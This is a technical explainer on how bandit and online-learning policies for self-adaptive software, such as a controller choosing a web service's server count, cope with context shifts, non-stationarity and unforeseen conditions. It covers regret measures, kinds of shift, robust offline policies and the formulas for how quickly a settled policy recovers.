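# How well bandit and other online learning policies withstand context shifts and unforeseen conditions

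## Bandit policies and the systems that use them

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees the reward from that action, but not what the others would have given. A bandit policy is a rule for choosing actions to maximize the total reward. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Research on the problem dates back to the 1930s. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) lists ad placement, website optimization and packet routing among the modern uses of bandit methods.

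Engineers also use bandit policies to adjust software while it runs. The policy tries different configurations on live traffic and gradually favours those that have worked. But traffic changes, and a policy that has settled on one configuration may keep using it long after another has become better. How long this lasts, and how much performance the system loses, depends a good deal on the policy.

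### One service, three arms

For example, a web service might run on one, two or three servers. Every minute, a controller picks how many to use, and at the end of the minute the service returns a score between 0 and 1, which is higher when responses are faster and lower when the servers cost more. Each number of servers is an arm, each minute is a round, and the score is the reward. The number of arms is $K$, here 3. The horizon, $T$, is the number of rounds used to judge the policy.

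The example simplifies a real research tool. *SWIM* (Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan) presents a simulated web application, built because experiments on real web servers are costly to set up, slow to run and impossible to repeat exactly. *Emergent Web Server* (Rodrigues Filho, Alberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the application's two controls: the number of servers, and a "dimmer" that sets how much optional content, mostly advertising, goes out with each response. One utility value combines latency, revenue and server cost. If the dimmer is fixed, the task reduces to the three-arm problem.

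*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic model. In each round $t$, the policy picks an arm $a_t$ and observes a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1 for that arm only. Each arm $a$ has a fixed reward distribution with a mean $\mu(a)$ that the policy does not know, and every reward is an independent draw from the chosen arm's distribution. A policy that relies on the distributions staying fixed is a stationary policy.

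The policy receives feedback only on the arm it picked, so an operator whose service always runs one server can never learn from it that two would do better. Exploration means trying an arm to learn about it, while exploitation means picking the arm that looks best on present evidence. Every round of exploration is a round of real service, so the operator pays to try three servers even if they turn out to be a waste of money.

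The best arm rarely depends on the software alone. In *Adaptive Warm-State Retention for Serverless Cold-Start Mitigation* (2026), for example, a bandit chooses how many seconds a cloud platform keeps an idle function loaded in memory. If the time is too short, the next request has to wait for a cold start, and if it is too long, the platform wastes capacity. The bandit's choices averaged 20.7 seconds on steady traffic and 58.3 seconds, close to the longest time available, on bursty traffic with idle gaps of 25 seconds. A context is the set of conditions in which a system operates for a time, such as steady or bursty traffic, and a context shift is a change from one context to another during operation.

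### Where the policy sits

Software that monitors itself and its surroundings and changes its own configuration while running is a self-adaptive system. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems*, divide such a system into two parts: a managed system that does the work users care about (the web service) and a managing system that adjusts it (the controller). The managing system runs a loop of four steps, usually abbreviated MAPE-K:

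- **Monitor:** collect response times, load and the current number of servers.
- **Analyse:** decide whether the service is meeting its goals and, if it isn't, what the options are.
- **Plan:** settle on an option and how to carry it out.
- **Execute:** start or stop servers.

The K in MAPE-K stands for the knowledge that all four steps share. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) allows analysis and planning to merge into a single decision-making component. A bandit policy can serve as that component, with monitoring supplying its reward and execution applying the arm it chooses. The policies below need little knowledge beyond a count and an average reward for each arm.

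In *Exploring Multi-armed Bandits Learning Strategies in the Emergent Web Server*, Rockembach, Garofalo and colleagues run this loop on a working web server with 42 configurations, which differ in how they handle caching, compression and concurrent requests. Their program picks a configuration, applies it, waits five seconds for the server to settle, measures the average response time and updates that configuration's average. The policy spends the first 42 rounds, about 8 per cent of a 500-round run, trying each configuration once before it has any basis for preferring one to another.

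Learning online can be worth the trouble because a hand-written rule, such as using three servers in heavy traffic, covers only the cases its author thought of. Rockembach and colleagues point out that a rule-driven system eventually meets a situation that no rule covers, and that a model trained in advance has much the same weakness if the situation was missing from its training. *Fancy Some Chips for Your TeaStore?* (2025) says more generally that designers can anticipate only some of the events that will upset a system. Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *POLARIS*, favour a different remedy, a team of language-model agents, but also argue that existing controllers cope badly with "unknown unknowns", conditions that nobody foresaw or designed for.

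*Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) notes that learning during operation can become impractical when it takes many iterations, and that random trial gets slower as the number of possible adaptations grows. Someone also still has to choose the arms and define the reward in advance. If a surge needs four servers, a policy with a maximum of three will never discover that.

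### Three stationary policies

All three policies below use the sample mean of each arm. Let $n_t(a)$ be the number of times the policy has picked arm $a$ in the first $t$ rounds. Then

$$\bar\mu_t(a) = \frac{1}{n_t(a)} \sum_{s \le t,\; a_s = a} r_s .$$

This average weights all of an arm's past rewards equally, which is sensible while the mean rewards stay constant but causes problems once they change.

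**Explore-then-commit** (Slivkins's name for it is "Explore-first") separates learning from earning completely:

1. Pick each arm $N$ times.
2. Find the arm with the highest sample mean.
3. Pick that arm in all the remaining $T - KN$ rounds.

With $N = 20$, the web service runs trials for its first hour and none after that. A small $N$ risks committing permanently to the wrong arm, while a large $N$ uses many rounds on arms that are plainly bad. Slivkins balances these two problems by letting $N$ grow roughly as $(T/K)^{2/3}$, which requires knowing the horizon $T$ in advance.

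**Epsilon-greedy** spreads its exploration across the rounds. In each round, it picks an arm uniformly at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest sample mean. Rockembach and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1, after trying every arm once. With three arms and a constant $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the policy keeps picking an inferior arm in at least one round in fifteen on average, however much it has learned. Slivkins's version avoids this by reducing the probability over time, with $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/3}(K \log t)^{1/3}$.

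Neither policy adjusts its exploration to what it has seen. Under epsilon-greedy, an arm that has scored 0.1 on every try gets as many random trials as one that is nearly tied for the lead. **UCB1** (UCB is short for upper confidence bound) directs its trials better. It picks every arm once, and from then on picks the arm with the largest index

$$\bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds already played. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the policy picks the arm and creeps upward while the policy neglects it. An arm can therefore win a round either because it has paid well or because the policy has hardly tried it, and Slivkins observes that either is a good reason to pick it.

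Suppose the first three minutes give 0.3 with one server, 0.8 with two and 0.6 with three. The next four rounds then go as follows.

| Round | Index, 1 server | Index, 2 servers | Index, 3 servers | Pick | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.30 + 1.48 = 1.78 | 0.80 + 1.48 = 2.28 | 0.60 + 1.48 = 2.08 | 2 servers | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.30 + 1.67 = 1.97 | 0.75 + 1.18 = 1.93 | 0.60 + 1.67 = 2.27 | 3 servers | 0.5 |
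| 6 | 0.30 + 1.79 = 2.09 | 0.75 + 1.27 = 2.02 | 0.55 + 1.27 = 1.82 | 1 server | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.25 + 1.34 = 1.59 | 0.75 + 1.34 = 2.09 | 0.55 + 1.34 = 1.89 | 2 servers | – |

In round 4 all the bonuses are equal, so the policy picks the two-server arm, which has the best sample mean. This second try cuts that arm's bonus from 1.48 to 1.18, and the three-server arm, tried only once, moves ahead. In round 6 the policy picks the one-server arm, which has the worst record, only because it has tried that arm once and the others twice. By round 7 every arm has been tried twice, and the two-server arm leads again.

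The bonus is designed for rewards between 0 and 1, but Rockembach and colleagues used the negative of the response time in milliseconds as the reward and left the bonus unchanged. If two configurations differ by 50 milliseconds, a bonus of one or two hardly matters, and the policy will explore far less than intended. That would fit their observation that UCB1 avoided very slow configurations and kept testing those with similar response times.

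UCB1 outperformed epsilon-greedy in two of three experiments by Rockembach and colleagues. Epsilon-greedy had the better average response time over 500 rounds of text-only requests, while UCB1 did better over 500 rounds of mixed text and image requests and over 1,000 rounds of image-only requests. Rockembach and colleagues conclude that UCB1 settled on the best configuration more quickly and accurately, and they credit its lead partly to its moving off configurations that had begun to perform poorly. This is thin evidence of robustness, because each of the 42 configurations was tried only about 12 times on average in 500 rounds, or 24 times in 1,000, and an average of so few results is still easy to shift.

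### Regret and dynamic regret

Total reward is a poor yardstick on its own, because some services are easier to run well than others. Researchers instead measure what a policy lost against a benchmark. The usual benchmark is the single best fixed arm, and the shortfall against it is the policy's regret. To allow for changing conditions, write $\mu_t(a)$ for the mean reward of arm $a$ in round $t$. Then

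$$R(T) = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a_t).$$

Slivkins proves that, while each arm's mean reward stays constant, the expected regret of explore-then-commit over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$, and that of UCB1 no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of arms. For 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 460 and 100, ignoring constants. Epsilon-greedy with the shrinking $\varepsilon_t$ has the same regret rate as explore-then-commit and doesn't require the horizon to be known in advance.

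None of these guarantees covers a service whose best arm changes, and there the benchmark itself becomes too easy. Dynamic regret compares the policy with whichever arm is best in each round:

$$D(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \mu_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a_t).$$

Suppose the web service can run either one server or three in each of 1,000 rounds. Traffic is light for the first 600 rounds, and the mean reward is 0.8 with one server and 0.4 with three. Traffic then jumps, and for the last 400 rounds the mean reward is 0.3 with one server and 0.8 with three. Running one server throughout would earn an expected total of 480 + 120 = 600, and running three would earn 240 + 320 = 560, so the best fixed arm is one server.

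Explore-then-commit, with 20 tries of each arm, will very probably commit to one server and stay there. It loses 0.4 in each of the 20 rounds it spent on three servers, so its expected regret is only 8. The best arm in each round would have earned 480 + 320 = 800, while the policy earned 592, so its dynamic regret is 208. Nearly all of that comes from the 400 rounds in which it ran an overloaded server. A policy with the same early losses that moved to three servers 50 rounds after the jump would have earned 767. Its dynamic regret is 33, and its regret is −167 because it earned more than any fixed arm.

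The two measures differ by exactly 200 for both policies, and this is no accident. Subtract one formula from the other and the policy's own choices cancel:

$$D(T) - R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_a \mu_t(a) - \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(a).$$

What is left depends only on the conditions and can never be negative. So if several policies face the same sequence of conditions, regret and dynamic regret rank them identically. The danger lies in a single low figure quoted by itself, because low regret may only mean that every fixed arm did badly. (The identical ranking can fail if conditions respond to the policy's choices, since then no two policies face the same sequence.)

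*On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that most work on nonstationary bandits uses dynamic regret, but it uses a less strict measure itself, which requires only an arm whose mean exceeds a fixed threshold. That measure may better suit an operator who has promised responses within a second and gains nothing from faster ones. *Regret Bounds for Competitive Resource Allocation with Endogenous Costs* (2026) calls dynamic regret the more informative measure when the environment changes.

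Dynamic regret is harder to keep low, however. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (Qian and Wei, 2026) gives the best achievable growth rates as $\sqrt{KT}$ for ordinary regret and $\sqrt{SKT}$ for dynamic regret, where $S - 1$ is the number of times the rewards change. With nine changes, the second rate is about three times the first. Qian and Wei consider ordinary regret the natural target when an environment is mostly stable with a few corrupted stretches, and dynamic regret the natural target when the environment itself changes. But they also show that an engineer may not be able to tell from the data which case applies, because a stable environment with $S/2$ corrupted stretches can look exactly like a changing one with $S - 1$ changes. For example, ten minutes of heavy traffic can produce the same rewards whether it is a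 disturbance to ignore or a new context to adapt to.

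## Describing the changes a system may meet

Before choosing a policy, it helps to write down what may change and how much of it the policy will observe. *Adapting with Regret*, Alberts's 2022 thesis on bandits in self-adaptive systems, lists features of a system that matter for using a bandit policy, including whether and how the context changes and how many configurations there are to choose from.

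The three policies described so far observe only their own rewards. In a contextual bandit, the policy also observes a context $x_t$ at the start of each round, such as the current level of traffic, and can pick different arms in different contexts. How often each context occurs and how well each arm does in it can then change separately. In the web service example, suppose that using one server has a mean reward of 0.8 in light traffic and 0.3 in heavy traffic, while using three has a mean reward of 0.4 in light traffic and 0.8 in heavy traffic.

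### Kinds of change

If heavy traffic goes from 20 per cent of rounds to 70 per cent while those four means stay the same, the change is a covariate shift. If $P$ is the old joint distribution of contexts $X$ and rewards $Y$, and $Q$ is the new one, then $Q_X \neq P_X$ but $Q_{Y|X} = P_{Y|X}$. A policy that observes the traffic can keep what it has learned, because the best arm for each level of traffic is the same. For a policy that doesn't observe it, the best arm changes from one server to three, because the average reward falls from 0.70 to 0.45 with one server and rises from 0.48 to 0.68 with three.

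Suk and Kpotufe (2020), in *Self-Tuning Bandits over Unknown Covariate-Shifts*, give the example of a clinical trial that moves to a new population. The patients differ, but a given medical history still predicts the same response to treatment, so the old data remain useful. How useful depends on whether the old population included enough patients like the new ones. Suk and Kpotufe measure this with a transfer exponent $\gamma$, for which some constant $C > 0$ satisfies

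$$P_X(B) \ge C\, r^{\gamma}\, Q_X(B)$$

for every region $B$ of contexts with diameter $r \le 1$. If $\gamma = 0$, every region had at least a fixed fraction of its present share of the contexts before the shift. If $\gamma = 1$, that fraction may shrink in proportion to the region's diameter. Only $\gamma = \infty$ will do if some new contexts lie where there were none before. Their policy needs to know neither $\gamma$ nor the round in which the shift happens.

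Even this mild kind of shift can do damage. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, point out that a policy's mistakes about a rare group of customers do little harm until that group grows. Logged data also has gaps that depend on the policy that collected it. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (2024) therefore treats a change of policy as a separate shift from a change in the contexts. If the old controller almost never ran three servers in light traffic, its logs contain little about that combination, even if light traffic was common.

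An arm's reward can also change while the context stays the same. Blanchet and colleagues call this concept drift, and give the example of young, educated customers who buy cloud storage in one country and prefer flash drives in another. For the web service, a price rise might cut the reward for three servers in heavy traffic from 0.8 to 0.2, which would make one server the better choice. The old data would then be misleading, and observing the traffic wouldn't help.

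Some changes in rewards do not affect which arm is best. *Best Arm Identification for Bandits with Shifting Means* (2026) studies disturbances that raise or lower all arms' mean rewards by the same amount, as a slow database might do to the servers that rely on it. The ranking of the arms does not change, but a policy that tried one server before the slowdown and three others during it will compare them unfairly. The shifts may depend on everything that has happened so far, so no guarantee is possible unless the policy picks its arms partly at random. If its choices were predictable, a disturbance could lower the reward every time it tried the best arm.

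Sometimes the cause of a change is hidden. For example, another company's job on the same physical machine might sometimes slow the service, and the controller would observe only that its rewards had changed. *Regime Switching Bandits* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) models such cases with a hidden state that switches at random among a fixed set of values and determines the reward distributions of all the arms. The policy has to learn both the rewards and the switching probabilities. In *A Direct Approach for Handling Contextual Bandits with Latent State Dynamics* (2026), the context that the policy observes also depends on the hidden state, which gives the policy another clue to that state. A jump in requests, for example, may suggest that a sale has started.

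A controller may also have only a forecast of the context, since the exact workload is unknown until it arrives. Yang and Ren (2021), in *Robust Bandit Learning with Imperfect Context*, assume that the forecast is never wrong by more than a set amount $\Delta$, and that the policy learns the true context at the end of the round. Maximising the worst-case reward and minimising the worst-case regret can then lead to different choices. Suppose the forecast leaves both light and heavy traffic possible. One server gives a mean reward of 0.9 in light traffic and 0.3 in heavy traffic, while three servers give 0.4 and 0.5. Three servers have the better worst-case reward (0.4 against 0.3), but one server has the smaller worst-case regret (0.2, in heavy traffic, against 0.5 for three servers in light traffic). Yang and Ren offer a policy for each aim, and recommend maximising the worst-case reward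 where very low rewards would be dangerous. Both policies continue to lose some reward to forecast errors, however well they learn the rewards.

Finally, an old context can return. Traffic that rises every morning and falls every night produces about 60 changes in a month, but only two contexts. *A New Bandit Setting Balancing Information from State Evolution and Corrupted Context* (2020) notes that gradually forgetting old rewards helps a policy adapt faster to a change, but forces it to relearn old states when they return. A useful description of the changes therefore includes how many distinct contexts there are and whether the policy can use its observations to tell them apart.

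### Measuring the amount of change

The simplest measure is $L$, the number of change points, which are the rounds in which at least one arm's reward distribution differs from the round before. Another is the total variation, which adds up the sizes of the changes:

$$V = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_a |\mu_t(a) - \mu_{t-1}(a)|.$$

*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (2014) limits the total change in mean rewards to a variation budget, $V$. The changes may use up this budget slowly over the whole horizon or in a few early shocks.

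Both measures can make an environment look harder than it is. If every arm's mean reward goes up by 0.2 in one round and down by 0.2 in the next, then over 1,000 rounds $L$ is 999 and $V$ is about 200, yet the best arm never changes. Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, propose to count only changes that leave a policy with no good arm to stay on. Let $g_t(a) = \max_{a'} \mu_t(a') - \mu_t(a)$ be the expected loss from picking arm $a$ in round $t$. An arm incurs significant regret between rounds $s_1$ and $s_2$ if

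$$\sum_{t=s_1}^{s_2} g_t(a) \ge \sqrt{K(s_2 - s_1 + 1)}.$$

A significant shift happens in the first round by which every arm has incurred significant regret over some stretch of rounds since the previous significant shift (or since the start). The threshold for significant regret is roughly what a policy would lose anyway by exploring all $K$ arms afresh over the same stretch. This version of the formula comes from *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (Suk, 2024). The original leaves out the "+ 1", which makes little difference.

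In this sequence of 50 rounds, the service can run one server or three. Both arms slow down for a while, then a three-minute surge occurs, and later a lasting surge begins.

| Rounds | Mean reward, 1 server | Mean reward, 3 servers | Best arm | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 server | – |
| 11–20 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 server | 0.2 |
| 21–23 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 servers | 0.6 |
| 24–30 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 server | 0.5 |
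| 31–50 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 servers | 0.5 |

The rewards change at rounds 11, 21, 24 and 31, so $L = 4$. Adding the last column gives $V = 1.8$. The best arm switches three times.

Only one significant shift occurs. The three-server arm loses 0.4 per round from the start, and after 13 rounds its total loss of 5.2 passes the threshold of $\sqrt{26} \approx 5.1$. The one-server arm loses 1.5 in the short surge, well below the threshold of $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.4$ for three rounds. It reaches the threshold only in the lasting surge, when its loss after eight rounds is $4 = \sqrt{16}$. By then both arms have incurred significant regret, so the shift falls in round 38, seven rounds after the traffic changed. Three servers remain the best choice from then on, so no further significant shift occurs.

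A constant loss of $g$ per round has to last about $K/g^2$ rounds to count as significant regret, so small losses can go on for a very long time. Suk gives an example of an arm that is never the best but always safe. If running two servers always did 0.05 worse than the better of running one or three, a policy could stay on two servers for almost 1,200 rounds without significant regret, however often the better of the other two arms changed.

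An operator may disagree that such losses are insignificant. With the 42 configurations that Rockembach and colleagues tested, a loss of 0.5 per round would have to last 168 rounds before it counted as significant. That threshold makes sense as a measure of how hard the learning problem is, but the number of configurations makes no difference to the users of a slow website, so a promise about response times needs its own limit on how long poor performance may last.

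In *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2023) count only changes in contexts that the policy actually meets. If the best arm for heavy traffic changes overnight and reverts before morning, a service that had only light traffic that night loses nothing.

The strength of a guarantee also depends on the measure of change, with the number of change points $L$ better suited to sudden changes and total variation $V$ to slow drift. Suk and Kpotufe's 2022 paper gives achievable dynamic regret of order $\sqrt{(L+1)KT}$ in terms of $L$ and $\sqrt{KT} + (KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in terms of $V$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose there are two arms and 10,000 rounds, and one arm's mean reward falls by 0.5. If it falls in a single jump, then $L = 1$ and $V = 0.5$, so the first expression is 200 and the second is about 600. If it falls evenly over 500 rounds,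 $L$ is 500 and the first expression rises to about 3,200, while $V$ and the second expression stay the same.

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) distinguishes prior-based methods, which require the amount of change as an input, from prior-free methods, which don't. Few operators can predict how many times their traffic will change next year, but some policies adapt to significant shifts without needing the number of shifts in advance.

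### When "non-stationary" is ambiguous

All of these measures assume that each arm's reward distribution in each round is clear. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that it may not be. In their example, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.8 in every round and otherwise pays 0. For the other arm, a fair coin toss in each round sets the probability of paying 1 to either 0 or 1. One can describe this second arm's distribution as changing in about half of all rounds or, equally well, as never changing, with a 0.5 probability of paying 1 in every round. No policy could tell which description is right, because the rewards it observes are the same under both.

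Over 1,000 rounds, $L$ and $V$ are both about 500 under the first description and zero under the second. Dynamic regret has the same problem. An oracle that knew the result of each coin toss would earn 0.9 per round on average, but no real policy can beat 0.8, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. The best possible policy therefore has a dynamic regret of 100 after 1,000 rounds, which looks like a failure to adapt.

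A policy built for change can do worse here than an ordinary one. Thompson sampling picks each arm with a probability equal to the chance, given the data so far, that it is the best arm. Liu and colleagues find that several non-stationary versions would pick the coin-toss arm in at least half of all rounds, because its current probability may be 1. Each such pick loses 0.3 on average, so the average loss is at least 0.15 per round. Ordinary Thompson sampling treats the arm as an even bet and would avoid it.

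Liu and colleagues propose to call a bandit stationary if, for any sequence of arms, the joint distribution of the rewards is the same whichever rounds the policy picks them in. The coin-toss bandit is stationary under this definition. An earlier definition, in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022), required that reordering the rounds leave the joint distribution of all the arms' rewards unchanged. Under that definition, a bandit can count as non-stationary because of dependence between the arms' rewards in the same round, which a policy that observes one reward at a time cannot detect.

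An operator can't use the new definition to classify a running service, because nobody knows the joint distribution of its rewards. But the example suggests that it is useful to ask whether conditions last long enough for a policy to learn about them and then benefit. If the coin toss happened once every 200 rounds on average, the policy could check the second arm occasionally and stay on it while its rewards were high. If traffic flips at random every minute and the controller can't observe it, the flips are noise, and the operator should want a policy that averages over them.

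### Unknown unknowns

The changes described so far are ones that someone could anticipate. Smithson, in *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, traces the usual four-way table of knowns and unknowns to a 1993 paper by the philosopher Ann Kerwin. Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, apply two of its categories to software. They use "known unknown" for a situation that the system has not experienced but has some means of handling, such as learning, and "unknown unknown" for one that nobody foresaw. *Adapting with Regret* uses "unknown unknowns" more loosely, for any situations that nobody specifically designed for.

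Bandits are much better suited to contexts that engineers foresee, even if they don't know the best action, than to contexts they don't foresee. Suppose the engineers expect that a television appearance might bring ten times the usual traffic, but don't know how many servers would then be best. They can check that the available arms include plausible numbers of servers, simulate the surge, and measure how long a policy takes to find the best arm.

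Now suppose that automated crawlers flood the site, which nobody anticipated. A bandit policy can respond without identifying the crawlers, because they change its rewards as any hidden context would. It may learn that three servers now score best. But the score measures response speed and cost, so the policy has learned a good way to serve visitors whom the operator would prefer to block, and it can't block them because blocking isn't one of its arms.

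A policy can therefore cope with an unforeseen context only if one of its arms is good enough there and the reward still measures what the operator wants. It also has to keep testing other arms or detect the change in some other way. Dusparic and Cardozo raise further difficulties for systems that try to identify their current conditions. The system may be unable to sense a new condition, represent it, or determine that it matters. Its goals may also have become impossible to meet, in which case it could at least report to a human which states it can still reach. They suggest storing past behaviour by the conditions in which it was used and starting from the closest match, since learning from scratch during operation could hurt performance.

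Nobody can test directly for unknown unknowns because, as Welsh (2019) remarks in *What do you know?*, thinking of an example turns it into a known unknown. An engineer can still hide a familiar context from the policy and see how it performs, because a policy that observes only rewards has no information about whether its designers expected a change. Such a test shows something about how the policy learns, but much less about whether the arms and the reward will suit a situation that nobody has imagined.

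Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*, asked 51 researchers who work on self-adaptive systems about unanticipated change. Over 70 per cent thought that engineers could build such systems to cope with it. These are opinions, and they don't establish which changes the systems could handle or how well.

### Preparing offline for a bounded shift

Distributionally robust policy learning takes a different approach to the unforeseen. The work by Blanchet and colleagues starts from a fixed set of records from one environment and produces a policy for another, without any learning after deployment. If $P_0$ is the old distribution of contexts and rewards, the aim is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

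$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P:\, D(P \| P_0) \le \delta} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\text{reward of } \pi].$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For distributions over a finite set of outcomes, it is $D(P\|P_0) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)}$. The policy is designed for the worst distribution within the radius $\delta$, whether the contexts or the rewards have changed.

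Suppose an operator has to fix the number of servers for a month without observing the traffic. One server earns 0.8 in light traffic and 0.3 in heavy, and two servers earn 0.65 and 0.60. Traffic has been heavy in 10 per cent of rounds, so one server has averaged 0.75 and two would have averaged 0.645. A radius of $\delta = 0.312$ allows the share of heavy traffic to rise to about 40 per cent. With that share, one server would earn 0.60 and two would earn 0.63, so the robust choice is two servers. If the traffic stays as it was, two servers will earn 0.105 less per round than one.

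Blanchet and colleagues compare this loss of reward to an insurance premium, and suggest two ways of choosing $\delta$. One is to estimate it from differences between environments already on record, as they do with voting data from different cities in Michigan. This assumes that the next shift will resemble past ones. The other is to decide how much reward one is willing to give up and take the largest $\delta$ that stays within that limit. This makes the loss clear, but gives no reason to believe that the shift will stay within the radius. In the example, accepting a loss of 0.12 per round would give protection up to 40 per cent heavy traffic, whether the real risk was 20 per cent or 90.

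Choosing the radius therefore means guessing the size of a shift that, by assumption, nobody has foreseen. Blanchet and colleagues accept that the reward may fall below the guaranteed level if the shift is larger than the radius, but argue that the policy that was best in the old environment would then do much worse. That is true of the worst kind of shift, but under other shifts the caution can reduce the reward. If all the traffic became light, the operator with two servers would earn 0.65 instead of 0.8.

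The choice of distance measure also assumes something about which changes will occur. KL divergence is infinite if the new distribution includes anything that had zero probability under the old one. If heavy traffic had never occurred, no radius, however large, would prepare the service for it. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses optimal transport, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. Traffic slightly above the old maximum can then count as a small shift. The method also sets separate limits for contexts and rewards, so an operator who expects new customers but stable server performance can allow a larger shift in contexts than in rewards. Someone still has to choose the limits and decide which differences are large.

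Regret has another meaning in this work. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026), for example, defines it as the gap between a policy's worst-case value and the best worst-case value any policy could achieve within the same radius. A policy can have zero regret in this sense and still do far worse than the best policy for the conditions that actually arise.

Preparing offline has the great advantage of protecting a policy from the first round. Blanchet and colleagues note that a company that starts learning afresh in a new market may lose its customers before it has learned much. A bandit policy doesn't need a radius, but it can only learn from a change after it happens, and it incurs losses while it adapts. The two approaches can be combined by starting with a robust policy and improving it through online learning, though Blanchet and colleagues leave this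 to future work.

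## Why a settled policy is slow to change

Stationary policies estimate the value of each arm by its average reward over the whole run. When conditions change, the old rewards stay in that average until the end of the run, so new rewards must accumulate to outweigh them. The number needed is easy to calculate for a policy that favours the arm with the highest sample mean.

### The recovery rule

Suppose a policy has picked an arm $n$ times for an average reward of $a$, and the arm now pays $b$ on average. After $k$ more pulls (a pull is one use of an arm), its sample mean will be about

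$$\frac{na + kb}{n + k}.$$

If a rival arm has a sample mean $m$ somewhere between $a$ and $b$, the two arms change places once

$$k > \frac{n(m-a)}{b-m}.$$

The formula applies whether an arm gets worse or better, because both differences change sign together. The number of new pulls is proportional to the number of old ones, so the delay grows with the length of the quiet period.

Suppose the incumbent (the arm that the policy currently favours) has been pulled 1,000 times when its mean reward falls from 0.8 to 0.2, while a rival's stays at 0.5. The policy needs $1{,}000 \times 0.3/0.3 = 1{,}000$ more pulls to change its choice. After 500 of them, the incumbent's sample mean is still 0.6. With one-minute rounds, a service whose rewards had been stable for a week would take about another week to switch.

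The policy takes longer to switch after a smaller fall. If the incumbent falls only to 0.4, the policy needs 3,000 more pulls, but each one loses 0.1 instead of 0.3, so the total loss is still 300. In general, the policy makes $n(a-m)/(m-b)$ more pulls and loses $m-b$ on each, for a total loss of $n(a-m)$. An operator can therefore use ordinary logs to estimate the loss if the current configuration failed, by multiplying the number of times the policy has used it by its lead over the runner-up in average reward. The loss is smaller only if the run ends, or conditions change again, before the policy has switched.

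### A worse incumbent or a better alternative

In another case, the incumbent stays at 0.5 while a rarely used arm improves from 0.2 to 0.8. The recovery rule again requires as many new pulls as old ones, but this arm has few old ones. With two arms and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, epsilon-greedy picks it in one round in 20, or about 50 times in 1,000 rounds. The rate stays the same after the improvement, so the 50 new pulls take about another 1,000 rounds.

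Raising $\varepsilon$ doesn't help, because more exploration before the shift also leaves more outdated evidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the policy has 100 old pulls to outweigh and makes one new pull every ten rounds, so it again needs 1,000 rounds. Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink over time, as Slivkins does, makes the policy even slower to change. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $t^{-1/3}$, exploratory pulls accumulate as $t^{2/3}$, and doubling their number takes about 1,800 further rounds.

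The two delays may be equally long, but they have different causes. When the incumbent gets worse, new evidence arrives in nearly every round, but the old average outweighs it. An alarm on the service's recent scores would detect the decline at once. The same alarm would miss an improvement in an unused arm, because the improvement doesn't affect those scores and only exploration can reveal it.

UCB1 responds very differently in the two cases. The table gives approximate delays for two arms after 1,000 rounds without a shift, assuming every reward equals its arm's mean.

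| Policy | Incumbent falls from 0.8 to 0.2, rival stays at 0.5 | Unused arm rises from 0.2 to 0.8, incumbent stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Never switches | Never switches |
| Epsilon-greedy, any constant $\varepsilon$ | Switches after 1,000 rounds | Switches after 1,000 rounds |
| UCB1 | Still picks the fallen arm in 570 of the next 1,000 rounds | Switches within about 30 rounds |

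UCB1 responds quickly to the improved arm because its uncertainty bonus eventually makes it retry any arm it has neglected. One good reward then raises the arm's sample mean by about $(b-a)/n$ and lowers its bonus by about $1/(2n)$ of its value. If the improvement $b-a$ is more than half the bonus, the index rises and the policy picks the arm again immediately. For a rival arm that has stayed at 0.5, each pull only shrinks the bonus, so the policy returns to the formerly best arm even though that arm has become worse.

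The wait for that first retry also grows the longer the policy has been running. When two arms' mean rewards differ by 0.3, UCB1 tries the worse arm about once every 30 rounds near round 1,000 and about once every 300 near round 10,000.

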